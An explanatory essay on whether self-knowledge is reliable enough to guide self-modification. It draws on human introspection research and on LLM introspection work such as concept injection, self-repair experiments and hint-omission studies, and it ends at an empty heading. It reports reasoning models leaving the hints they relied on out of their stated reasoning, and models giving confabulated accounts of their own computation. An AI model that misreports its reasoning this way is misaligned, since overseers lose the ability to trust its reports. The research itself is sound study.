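# Unreliable self-knowledge as a basis for deciding how to change oneself

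## What an agent needs to know about itself before it changes itself

A self-change is a change to an agent's own mind, instructions or code that the agent chooses or helps to choose. People make such changes when they take a drug to become less anxious or train themselves out of a habit. Some computer programs now make them too, by rewriting parts of their own code after failing a task. The agent relies on a self-model, which consists of its beliefs, from any source, about how it works and how it tends to behave. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s that people are often wrong about why they do what they do, and researchers have found similar errors in language models, the systems behind chatbots. The harm these errors cause depends on what the agent uses its self-model for.

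*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) describes a small experiment in which Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, answered 180 reasoning questions while following a short set of written instructions. One instruction was a deliberately bad rule that told the model to write the answers to counting questions as words. The marking program wanted numerals, so "five" failed where "5" would have passed, and accuracy on counting questions fell from 90% to zero. The model then saw one failed question at a time, along with its response, the correct answer and the instructions. It was asked to say what had gone wrong and write better instructions, which it would then have to follow.

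Twelve of these cases came from the number-word rule. In seven of them the model's diagnosis (its stated cause of the failure) mentioned the rule, and in six of those seven the model blamed itself for not following the rule, although it had. In one diagnosis it wrote that the assistant "failed to follow the playbook's specific rule for counting questions". None of the twelve rewrites neutralised the rule (repaired at least half of the failures it caused), and two stated it more firmly.

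The same model did much better with a second bad rule, to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. In five of six cases it attributed the failure to rounding when the question had not asked for it, restricted the rule accordingly, and repaired the failure. It never concluded that the rule itself was a mistake, so its diagnosis was only half right, but that was enough for the repair. The original prompt might have protected the number-word rule by telling the model to keep the rules about answer format, although lifting that restriction only raised the count from 0 of 11 rewrites to 1 of 11. Only one coder classified the diagnoses, and because Qwen3-4B is tiny by 2026 standards, the numbers may not carry over to larger models. Still, the text the model was given contained everything it needed for the right diagnosis.

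### Four steps of the decision

Deciding how to change oneself takes four steps. The agent explains the failure, chooses an edit (a specific change, such as a reworded rule), predicts what the edit will do, and checks the result. Real agents skip or combine steps. Qwen3-4B had to do only the first two, and the experimenter checked the result.

To explain a failure, an agent has to know what its behaviour depended on, not just that its answer was wrong. Qwen3-4B needed to identify that without the rule it would have written a numeral, which is a causal claim about its own processing.

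To choose an edit, an agent also needs a belief about which of the parts it can change affect its behaviour. The instructions contained a third planted bad rule, for questions about navigation, but the model ignored it, so deleting it would fix nothing. An agent that assumes its written instructions describe its behaviour can't tell this rule from the two that did damage. When the model had to rewrite the instructions without seeing any failures, it removed the rule it had ignored all four times.

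Before an edit, an agent has to predict the behaviour of a version of itself that does not exist yet, and side effects usually make this hard. The number-word rule mentioned only counting questions, yet it also spoiled answers to questions about coloured objects. An agent judging the rule by its wording would have missed this.

In principle, the check depends least on the self-model. Each rewritten version can be rescored on all 180 questions without asking the model how it works. But the choice of what to measure can still depend on the self-model. An agent that believes it failed because it didn't write numbers in words might well test whether the new version does so, find that it does, and conclude that the problem is solved. And if the edit has changed the agent's standards, the agent will judge the result by different standards from the ones it had when it chose the edit.

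An agent that can easily test each change to itself and undo it can work from a poor diagnosis, because its mistakes will only waste some attempts. Someone deciding whether to have irreversible surgery needs a good diagnosis beforehand.

### Contents, processes and dispositions

A self-report is any statement an agent makes about itself. It can describe what is in the agent's mind at that moment ("I am thinking of a dog"), the process that led to a choice ("I chose it because of the price"), or a disposition the agent may never have shown ("I would give in under pressure").

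The claim about the price is harder to get right than it looks, because it implies that the buyer could have chosen differently at another price, and nothing she thinks in the shop can settle that. She may correctly report that she was thinking about the price and still be wrong that it affected her choice. The claim about pressure concerns a situation that has not happened, in which fear or fatigue will have changed her. Her friends might predict her choice better than she does. She might also correctly predict from past experience that she would give in, without knowing why. Accuracy about one of these things therefore does not carry over to another, and an agent's excellent record of reporting its current thoughts gives no particular reason to trust its account of its motives.

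The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) similarly distinguishes what people can learn by introspection from what they cannot. Philosophers generally do not think that people can discover their character traits directly by introspection, and nobody can know by introspection alone that she will feel depressed if her candidate loses in November. Even the things people can introspect may not all involve the same mechanism.

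To decide how to change itself, an agent mostly needs to know about its processes and dispositions. Explaining a failure requires a claim about a process, and predicting an edit's effects requires a claim about future dispositions. Mental contents matter mainly at the end, when the agent asks whether it likes the result. But the mental states that philosophers most often treat as open to introspection are current experiences and attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Many hold that we learn about our personality traits and the bases of our decisions in much the way we learn about other people.

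### Introspection, and reading one's own code

From here on, "introspection" means learning about one's own states by a route that an outside observer with the same information doesn't have. You can find out that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror, or learn about your mind from a brain scan or your past behaviour, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count these as introspection, since anyone else could learn about you in the same ways. Privileged access is an advantage over an equally informed outsider in knowing one's own states. Philosophers in the tradition of Descartes made much stronger claims, for instance that some judgements about one's own mind cannot be false, but a decision about how to change oneself doesn't require anything that strong.

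By this definition, a program that reads its own source code is not introspecting. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. An engineer with the same files could do all of this. A log is usually better evidence of what an agent did than the agent's own account. But code explains only part of an agent's behaviour when most of that behaviour comes from a neural network that the code calls.

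A language model is a neural network that takes in text, computes which piece of text is likely to come next, adds a piece and repeats. Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, set by training, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's weights, so its effects last. Steering adds a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations to change what the model does, and it works only while someone keeps adding the vector. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, made such a vector by subtracting a model's activations on a control text from its activations on a text in capital letters. The result represented something like "all caps".

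Engineers call the ordinary text and code around a model its scaffolding. This includes standing instructions, tools the model can call, and programs that give it tasks and store its answers. An agent can easily read and edit its scaffolding, as Qwen3-4B did with its instructions. It could also print out all of its weights, but it would learn almost nothing from them about why it wrote "five". To help answer such questions, researchers build interpretability tools, which read or explain a model's activations or weights from outside.

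### When a report counts as introspective

Confabulation is giving a sincere but false explanation of one's own behaviour, based on what seems plausible and often without any sense of guessing. Qwen3-4B's diagnosis fits this description, so far as "sincere" means anything for a model of that size, because ignoring an instruction is a common failure and therefore a plausible explanation. Language models have a particular reason to be prone to confabulation. As Lindsey points out, their training text includes examples of introspection, so a model can learn to write convincing descriptions of an inner life whether or not they match its internal states.

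Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, therefore sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. *Accuracy* means that a model's report about itself is true. Models fail this condition when they claim knowledge they lack or misdescribe how they did a calculation. *Grounding* means that the report depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have produced a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer (the standard design for language models) is accurate but not grounded, as it only says what training taught it to say.

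*Internality* requires the influence to run inside the model and not through its output. Suppose someone steers a model so that it keeps returning to one subject. After a few sentences, the model can detect the pattern by reading what it has written, as any reader could, but this doesn't satisfy internality.

The remaining condition, *metacognitive representation*, is the hardest to establish. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" while asking what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love" just because "love" was the easiest word to produce next. To meet the condition, the model must already have represented internally that it was having that thought. Lindsey concedes that his experiments, in which he plants concepts in a model's activations and asks whether it notices anything, give only indirect evidence of this.

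*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) borrows a comparison from programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its activations, but correct reports about them do not establish whether it represents them *as* its own states. A crude rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation values grew too large could detect tampering reliably without any self-monitoring. Singh and colleagues use a demanding notion of introspection, and they accept that the standard would be lower on the view that we know our own minds by the same inferences we apply to other people.

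For a single edit, an agent may need only accurate beliefs about itself, since a true belief supports a good edit however the agent came by it. Grounding matters after the edit. If an agent's self-description doesn't depend on its state, the description will be the same before and after, and the agent can't use it to check the edit's effects. Whether the crude alarm counts as introspection seems less important, since an alarm that goes off at the right times is useful either way.

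### Where the question comes up

People who consider an enhancement, such as a drug or an implant to improve memory or mood, have to guess what else it will change, and they can't test it on a copy of themselves first. Software agents can experiment more often, and some already do. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes several that rewrite themselves, including Gödel Agent, which modifies its own program, and Live-SWE-Agent, which reworks its own tools in the middle of a job. Before any of these systems existed, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more far-reaching worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He asked what would happen if minds that can redesign themselves had to compete, using the example of "uploads", human minds running on computers after a detailed brain scan. Uploads can copy themselves almost instantly, so unless someone limits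 their numbers, the population grows until average income sinks to near subsistence, and anything that doesn't earn enough to cover its cost becomes a handicap. An upload might rent an arithmetic module, then a language module, then one that makes its personal decisions. Uploads that kept doing these tasks themselves would lose ground. In the worst case, nobody conscious would be left. In a milder case, the workers would still be conscious but would have lost humour, love and play because these were not profitable.

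Bostrom describes this outcome to challenge the assumption that evolution will keep producing things we value, not to predict it. His argument doesn't require anyone to be mistaken about themselves, since each upload could know exactly what it was giving up and give it up anyway to stay in business. Poor self-knowledge would presumably make matters worse, because an agent that doesn't know which parts of itself its enjoyment or values depend on might give up one of those parts by accident. Bostrom also warns that enhancing old capacities or adding new ones could have combined effects that are not fully predictable.

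In a footnote he suggests a remedy, the "safety pact". Before the change, you give agents you trust the power to reverse it if they believe it has altered you in a way you would not have approved of beforehand. An upload could appoint a copy of itself. The pact seems clearly worth having, because the altered mind is no longer the one checking the edit. Appointing a copy helps less with the diagnosis, because the copy starts with every false belief the original had about itself.

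## How people explain their own choices, and how often they are right

The first step in changing oneself is to explain a past failure, and psychologists have spent about half a century testing how well people explain their own behaviour. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, when someone asks why you enjoyed a party, you consider why people in general enjoy parties rather than look back at what produced your own enjoyment. You decide that it is usually because they like the other guests, and quickly check that your worst enemies weren't there.

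People learn many of these everyday theories from their culture, and the theories are often true. Nisbett and Wilson therefore expected people to explain their own choices correctly whenever the real cause was noticeable and plausible. But an outsider who held the same theories would be right just as often, so a correct explanation would not show that the person had introspected.

### Stockings and job applicants

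In one well-known experiment, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

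Nisbett and Wilson admit that some people may have denied being influenced to avoid looking silly. They also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, which would normally make the results unrepresentative. However, they were poor at picking such situations. Most of the factors they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of those they expected to be irrelevant influenced people.

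Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, raise a more serious objection, which they credit to Smith and Miller (1978). Shoppers usually look at a row of goods from left to right. Suppose a shopper compares each item with the one before and prefers the later one unless it seems worse. If all the items are identical, she will choose the last. She can then truthfully say that she chose on quality, because she was comparing quality, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. They compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced his choice.

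*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related complaint that sceptics confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself, when only the process is a proper target for introspection. This seems a fair defence of the shopper's honesty, but it doesn't help her much if she wants to change how she shops. She can describe her comparison correctly without knowing that a different order would have led her to choose a different pair, which she would need to know to shop better.

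The other experiment, which Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, tested whether outsiders can identify what influences people's judgements as well as those people can. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader was about to meet her. Participants judged the applicant in four ways, then estimated how much each fact had influenced each judgement. Because different participants saw different versions of the file, the experimenters could calculate each fact's actual average effect. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such facts would affect their own judgements.

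The table gives correlations, where 1 means that two sets of estimates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Judgement of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How much they liked her | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

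Participants were very accurate about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, where everyone knows that grades should count. The observers were also very accurate, and their guesses correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Participants knew essentially nothing about what had influenced their other three judgements, and the observers were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same everyday theories. They proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

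That is a sensible standard, but this experiment is a weak test of it. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts. If one participant cared more than most about good looks and said so, averaging would hide that she was right. Adair and Spinner (1981) add in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* that the comparison between participants and observers is confounded, and that the 1977 results may partly reflect participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted. According to Newell and Shanks, in several later experiments people predicted their own responses better than observers did.

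Newell and Shanks go further and conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. They think a fair test of awareness should ask what directly drove the decision, either during it or straight afterwards, give people the cues they had when they decided, and keep embarrassment from affecting the answer. Many well-known studies don't do this. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the review understates the evidence for unconscious influences. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has established an "intelligent" unconscious, but they warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist.

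### Explaining a choice one did not make

Group averages can show that people are often wrong, but not which people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that nobody was running a research programme to continue the famous 1977 work. They offered their own method, choice blindness, as a remedy.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick with a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

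Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Some had only two or five seconds to choose, but even those with unlimited time to choose between dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27%. The overall total was at most 26% even when the experimenters included swaps that participants said only afterwards they had noticed. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed more swaps but were too polite to say so.

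Most people had no difficulty explaining a choice they had not made. Some clearly confabulated, giving reasons that could apply only to the wrong photograph, such as a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that he had liked her smile, so some trace of the real choice survived. Three raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored them all for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those for real choices and those for swapped ones.

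An explanation's confidence and detail are therefore poor evidence that it is true. This does not show that people confabulate when nobody has tricked them. A person who receives a card she believes she chose has new evidence about her choice and no reason to distrust it. Using that evidence is reasonable, although in this case it misleads her.

People may also know more about their choices than they use. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), repeated the card swap but had an interviewer guide some participants through a description of how they had chosen. Those participants noticed more of the swaps. However, describing a choice in detail probably also helps a person remember the face. Noticing a swap shows that she knows which face she chose, but she could still be wrong about why she chose it.

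Split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy, provide dramatic examples of confabulation. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a snow scene that only his right hemisphere could see and a chicken's claw that only his left hemisphere could see. From a set of other pictures, his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picked a shovel, and his right hand picked a chicken. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, but he readily explained that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Such cases show that a brain can produce a fluent explanation without access to the cause. Because researchers have closely studied only a handful of these patients, all of whom had epilepsy and major brain surgery, we can't tell from them how often healthy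 people do this.

The introspection illusion, a term introduced by Emily Pronin, is people's mistaken belief that they can directly observe where their judgements come from. People tend to trust their own introspection while treating other people's as unreliable. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the belief survives partly because everyday life rarely corrects it. Their example is an insomniac who blames stress. He can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during his worst week, he can say that the stress must have exhausted him. The insomniacs Nisbett had interviewed for an earlier study tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety, and overlooked smaller causes such as a hot bedroom or smoking just before bed. Someone who wrongly blames stress might change jobs to sleep better when cooling his bedroom would have been enough.

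### Comparing people's reports with their actual choices

Researchers need to know how people really made ordinary choices to find out how often they explain them correctly. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, inferred this from long series of choices. They ran five studies with 1,144 people in the United States. In three, participants made choices and explained them. In the other two, observers tried to work out how the earlier participants had chosen.

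In the first three studies, each participant made 100 choices, each between two options described by nine attributes in a table. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In the third they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Participants were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to explain it later. Afterwards they reported which shortcuts they had used and how much each attribute had mattered, which Morris and colleagues call its weight.

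The researchers then fitted computational models to the choices. In the standard model a person gives each option $A$ a total value by multiplying the level of each attribute, $x_i(A)$, by its weight, $w_i$, and adding the results. The higher the value of $A$ compared with the alternative $B$, the more likely the person is to choose it:

$$V(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{9} w_i\,x_i(A), \qquad P(\text{choose } A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(V(A)-V(B))}}$$

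The number $\beta$ measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value. The weights run from −1 to 1, and a negative weight means the person wants less of something, such as traffic. For example, if someone keeps choosing larger homes with worse kitchens, the model fits best with a high weight on size and a low weight on the kitchen.

Many people simplify this calculation by looking at a single attribute, treating every attribute they care about as equally important, or registering only which option is better on an attribute and not by how much. These three shortcuts combine into five simplified methods, which makes six with the full calculation. For each person, the researchers computed how probable each method was given the 100 choices, with a penalty for more flexible models because those can fit almost anything. They tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose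 methods they knew, and it identified the right shortcuts for more than 80% of them. Only 40% of real participants used the full calculation. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone did, so they probably underestimated people's self-awareness.

People knew well how much weight they gave each attribute. The average correlation between the weights they reported and the weights that best fitted their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half the participants in the home studies used only one attribute, so they just had to name it. Without the people who used one attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate about which shortcuts they used. Between 35% and 47% reported all their shortcuts correctly, compared with 17% expected by chance.

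Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty did worst, at 0.32. The experts' average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right. The 1977 work seems to have made specialists too skeptical of people's self-knowledge, at least for this kind of choice.

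### Do the choosers know something that observers don't?

Accurate reports alone do not prove that people are introspecting, as the job-applicant study showed. Morris and colleagues therefore gave each observer all 100 choices of one earlier participant and paid observers more for describing more accurately how that person had chosen. The participants had received no such bonus, but their reports of their own weights were still clearly more accurate. Their average correlation was higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32. Participants also reported their shortcuts more accurately than observers did, but by a smaller margin.

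This result meets the standard that Nisbett and Wilson set, with observers who knew far more than theirs had. But the participants might have had private information that didn't come from introspection, such as a memory of always having hated small flats. Nisbett and Wilson had already allowed that such knowledge could give people an advantage over observers. If that knowledge explained the result, people with more experience of choosing homes or films should have been more accurate, but they weren't. Observers who resembled the participant in age, background and so on also did no better than other observers. Morris and colleagues accept that this doesn't settle the matter. They suggest secretly altering how people choose, using a visual cue whose effect is hard to guess, and seeing whether people can report the change. That would also be a good test of whether people could check an edit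 to themselves by introspection, since an edit changes how they choose in ways that old memories don't cover.

Individuals' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Differences in the method people used, how well the model fitted and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. Some of the rest must be noise, because each person's correlation is calculated from only nine attributes. None of the many traits measured, including reasoning ability and attention, reliably predicted accuracy.

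The nearest evidence on whether confidence tracked accuracy comes from questionnaires that asked people how much insight they had into themselves. People who claimed more insight were no more accurate. The questionnaires measured general self-confidence, and confidence in a particular answer might be a better guide to accuracy. But in the face experiment people sounded just as certain about choices they had never made, so there is little reason to rely on that confidence either. Someone deciding how to change herself has the same difficulty, because even if the average person is good at explaining such choices, she can't easily tell whether she is.

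### When explanations are accurate

How accurately people explain a choice seems to depend heavily on the kind of choice. Morris and colleagues gave people a table that named every attribute, so the possible causes were already in words, and people applied much the same method a hundred times. Few real choices are like this. In the card-swap experiment, participants had to explain a single choice between faces, with no list of attributes. People may be better at describing a policy they have followed many times than at explaining a single decision. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to notice when nobody has listed them, and that people may have reasons not to see or admit the biases in their choices about other people.

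It also matters whether people were attending to the cause as a possible cause. The shoppers could see where the stockings lay but had no reason to think about it. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar case from Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when other bystanders are present. The participants knew that the others were there but persistently denied that this had influenced them. By contrast, Morris and colleagues had asked their participants to watch how they were choosing. This is a problem for self-repair, because a failure that puzzles someone is more likely to have a cause she wasn't watching. The good results may therefore apply least to the failures that people most want to explain.

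Asking people sooner should help, since they forget what was present and fill the gap with stereotyped reasons, but they can still be wrong when asked immediately. In a 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at the same time. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum within 45 seconds. He immediately asked how they had got the idea, and even after persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord. Some had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had shown to be useless. All the people in this group credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Asking people while they are choosing might reveal more, although thinking about their reasons can change what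 they choose. The studies differ in too many ways to show how much timing alone matters. Morris and colleagues got their good results by asking after all 100 choices, while Johansson and colleagues asked within moments and heard reasons for choices that people had never made.

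## What language models can report about their own computation

Psychologists have to infer how a person chose from the choices she made, but researchers can also compare a language model's explanation with what it computed. A team at Anthropic did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the sum 36 + 59 and traced which internal features led to the answer. One path estimated that the total was somewhere near 92. Another worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

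Anyone who knew how schools teach addition would have given the same explanation. The model learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, but it had to find its own way of adding, and nothing in its training made its description match its method. The false explanation did no harm here, since the answer was right. But if the model kept getting sums wrong and tried to repair itself, it would look for a fault in a carrying step that it doesn't perform. However, the team traced the computation using a simplified stand-in trained to imitate parts of the model, and *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a stand-in may not match the original computation exactly.

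Other researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint to the answer the second time. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the model's written reasoning ought to mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so newer models may have different rates. Leaving out a hint is also a lesser fault than inventing a carrying step. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that these studies measure which influences models mention unprompted. A model might report more if asked directly.

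### Planting a state and asking about it

To check a report about an internal state, a researcher has to know what the state is, and the surest way to know is to put it there. Lindsey calls his method concept injection. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which reads a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and adds to it. For a concept such as "bread", he records these numbers at one layer just before the model answers the request "Tell me about bread", and subtracts their average over the same request for other words. That leaves a vector for whatever is special to bread. He then adds the vector back at the same layer while the model answers a different question:

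$$v_c = a(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{w} a(w), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\, v_c$$

Here $a(c)$ stands for the activations recorded for the concept $c$, the sum runs over the $N$ other words, $h$ is the model's state while it answers the new question, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. In the new question, the model is told that researchers can inject "thoughts" into it, and is asked whether it detects one and what the thought is about. Another language model scores the answer, which passes if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes that claim before mentioning the concept. The last requirement is for internality, so that the model can't rely on what it has already written.

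Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, passed about 20% of the time when the injection used the best layer and strength. The models that Anthropic had released to the public made no false claims in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones took over its answer. After an injection of "vegetables", for example, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes it denied detecting anything, but its next sentence showed the injection's influence. With "ocean" injected, it reported no unusual thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

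Lindsey tested whether the vectors simply make a model more inclined to say yes. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was plainly no, and the model agreed no more often than before. He also considered that the vector might make the model more likely to talk about oceans, and that claiming a detection was just the easiest way to bring them up. So he told the model to talk about any concept if it had detected nothing, and it still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

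The model did far worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had detected the concept. An agent trying to work out why it failed also lacks an explanation, because nobody tells it that something inside it may have changed or what to look for.

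Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to asking a model to explain its past behaviour. He forced an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into its activations from before that word, it accepted the word as intended. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier state and not just on the text of the conversation, as introspection should. But access to an earlier state helps only if nobody has tampered with that state. Here Lindsey had, and the model claimed a word it had not chosen, much like the people who explained why they preferred a face they had rejected.

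### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

To pass Lindsey's test, a model must notice an injection and name the injected concept, two abilities that may be largely unrelated. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two very large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model falsely reported an injection in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). With the injection at the layer that worked best, Qwen reported it in 54% of its coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer.

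When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be concrete, pleasant words. If the models had partly detected what the injected concept was, one would expect near misses, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd and then guess. On their account, the right guesses occur because the injection itself makes the model more likely to output the word, whether or not the model has recognised the concept.

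Lederman and Mahowald tested this account further by making the model say the concept word earlier in the conversation, where it would normally have said "Ok". This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 18 percentage points and detection by at most 11. In another experiment, they stopped the injection when the question ended. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but it mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Its wrong guesses also came earlier than its right ones, about 12 words into the answer compared with an average of 15 to 43, depending on the layer. The injection seems to have needed time to overcome the guess "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's picture of people, who get a real signal that something happened but invent a story about what it was.

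Some of Qwen's detections seem genuine, but fewer than the raw rates suggest. With injections at many layers, it was just as likely to say that a researcher had injected a thought into some other model. At one of the better settings, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time, but it said yes to the question about its own thoughts more often than to any of these.

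One result counts against the idea that models only guess the content of injected thoughts. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept pictures as well as text. It compared two questions under the same injection, one about injected thoughts and one asking for the first word that came to mind. Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept word 31% of the time when asked about thoughts and 3% of the time when asked for the first word that came to mind. If the injection simply made the model more likely to say the word, whatever the question, the two rates should have been closer. But none of the four other models that could follow both questions showed this advantage. The 3% figure also comes from a single wording of the question, and wording can change the answer a lot. Without any injection, Qwen3-235B gives "apple" a 97% probability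 when told to name a word and about 2% when told to name the first word that comes to mind.

### Odd prompts and odd activations

A model that correctly reports something unusual may still not know where it came from. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it, but they left the model's activations unchanged. When the only possible answers were "injected thought" and "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often chose "injected thought". This mistake isn't very serious, since the models had no way to report that the prompt was strange. When the researchers added a third answer for a manipulation of the text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "injected thought", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing".

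Singh and colleagues conclude that the original experiment can't distinguish awareness of one's own activations from a general sensitivity to anything irregular. They do not claim that models lack such awareness, nor would their result show that. The prompt stated the obsession, so an outsider could have classified those trials by reading it, and a model that gets them wrong may have misunderstood the question. Whatever its cause, the confusion is a serious problem for repair, because an agent should remove a strange instruction if that produced the failure, but rewording instructions may be useless if the cause is in its weights.

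Pictures produce a similar confusion. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma-3-27B a blank grey image and injected a concept. The model said it could see the object in 23% of trials at the usual injection strength and 51% at double that strength. When the picture contained a real object, the rate at which the model reported the injected concept fell from 35% (counting close matches) to 3%. With a slightly different wording of the question and no injection, it reported an injected thought for 93% of the pictures, typically an association such as "loyalty" for a dog. A false-alarm rate near zero therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

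Some earlier experiments had seemed to show introspection without any injection. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave models short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love or hate her. They sorted the descriptions into two groups by a measurement of the model's own activations, showed the model some labeled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which looked like knowledge of its own internal state. But Singh and colleagues found that the measurement closely tracked whether the action was wrong, so a model could get the labels right just by judging the action. When they built the measurement from randomly shuffled labels, which cut its link to the meaning of the text, accuracy dropped almost to the level reached by always choosing the more common label.

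They made the same objection to a test of whether models can detect when a claim in the prompt is overriding a fact they have learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The label again came from activations, but with three classes. Llama 3-70B had predicted it with accuracies of 46% and 54% on two versions of the task. Simple classifiers reached at least 50% and 55% using only the initial numerical codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the rest of the prompt or the model's later processing. Since the classifiers did at least as well with less information, the test gives no evidence that the model has privileged access. Injection avoids this objection because the text is the same whether or not a concept has been planted.

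### The parts of a model that produce the report

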